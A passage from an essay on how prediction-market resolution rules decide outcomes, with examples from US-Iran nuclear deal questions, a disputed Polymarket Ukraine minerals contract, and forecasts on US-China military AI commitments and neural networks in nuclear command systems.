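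PredictSix, a much smaller site, resolved a related question the other way. *Will Iran and US announce by 6/19 that they have agreed* (2026) asked about an agreement in principle on a nuclear deal, and it resolved no because the memorandum left enrichment limits and verification for later. Both rulings are defensible, since one question was about war and the other about nuclear limits. But someone who saw only the results could conclude either that there was a deal or that there wasn't.

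In a worse case, a Polymarket contract on a minerals deal between the United States and Ukraine resolved yes in March 2025, before the two countries had reached one. Holders of the UMA token voted on the resolution, and one large holder cast many of the votes, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. Traders in such a market have to forecast how token holders will vote as well as whether the event will happen.

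The Shenzhen understanding on military AI could easily cause a similar dispute. Bessent's remarks on CNBC might be enough for a yes if the question accepted a senior official's statement as proof, but the answer would be no if both governments had to confirm the same commitment.

Resolution criteria can also lower the odds by requiring public evidence. In 2022, Wehsener and colleagues asked Metaculus's professional forecasters whether the United States would build neural networks into its nuclear command systems by 2028. One forecaster thought this 60% likely but saw only a 35% chance that the public would find out, which gives 21%. The same forecaster thought China more likely to do it, at 70%, but gave a lower forecast of about 11% because the chance of the public finding out was only 15%. Requiring public evidence would also lower the odds for a private US–China promise not to train certain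 systems.

Polymarket has tightened its definition of a US-Iran nuclear deal. An earlier contract counted any publicly announced mutual agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, whether or not it took effect (Struct, *US-Iran nuclear deal by June 30?*). Later contracts require a written instrument with a measurable limit (Orrery, *US-Iran Final Nuclear Deal by…?*). An AI question with the later rule would exclude everything the United States and China have agreed on AI so far, but it would still count a very loose written cap.
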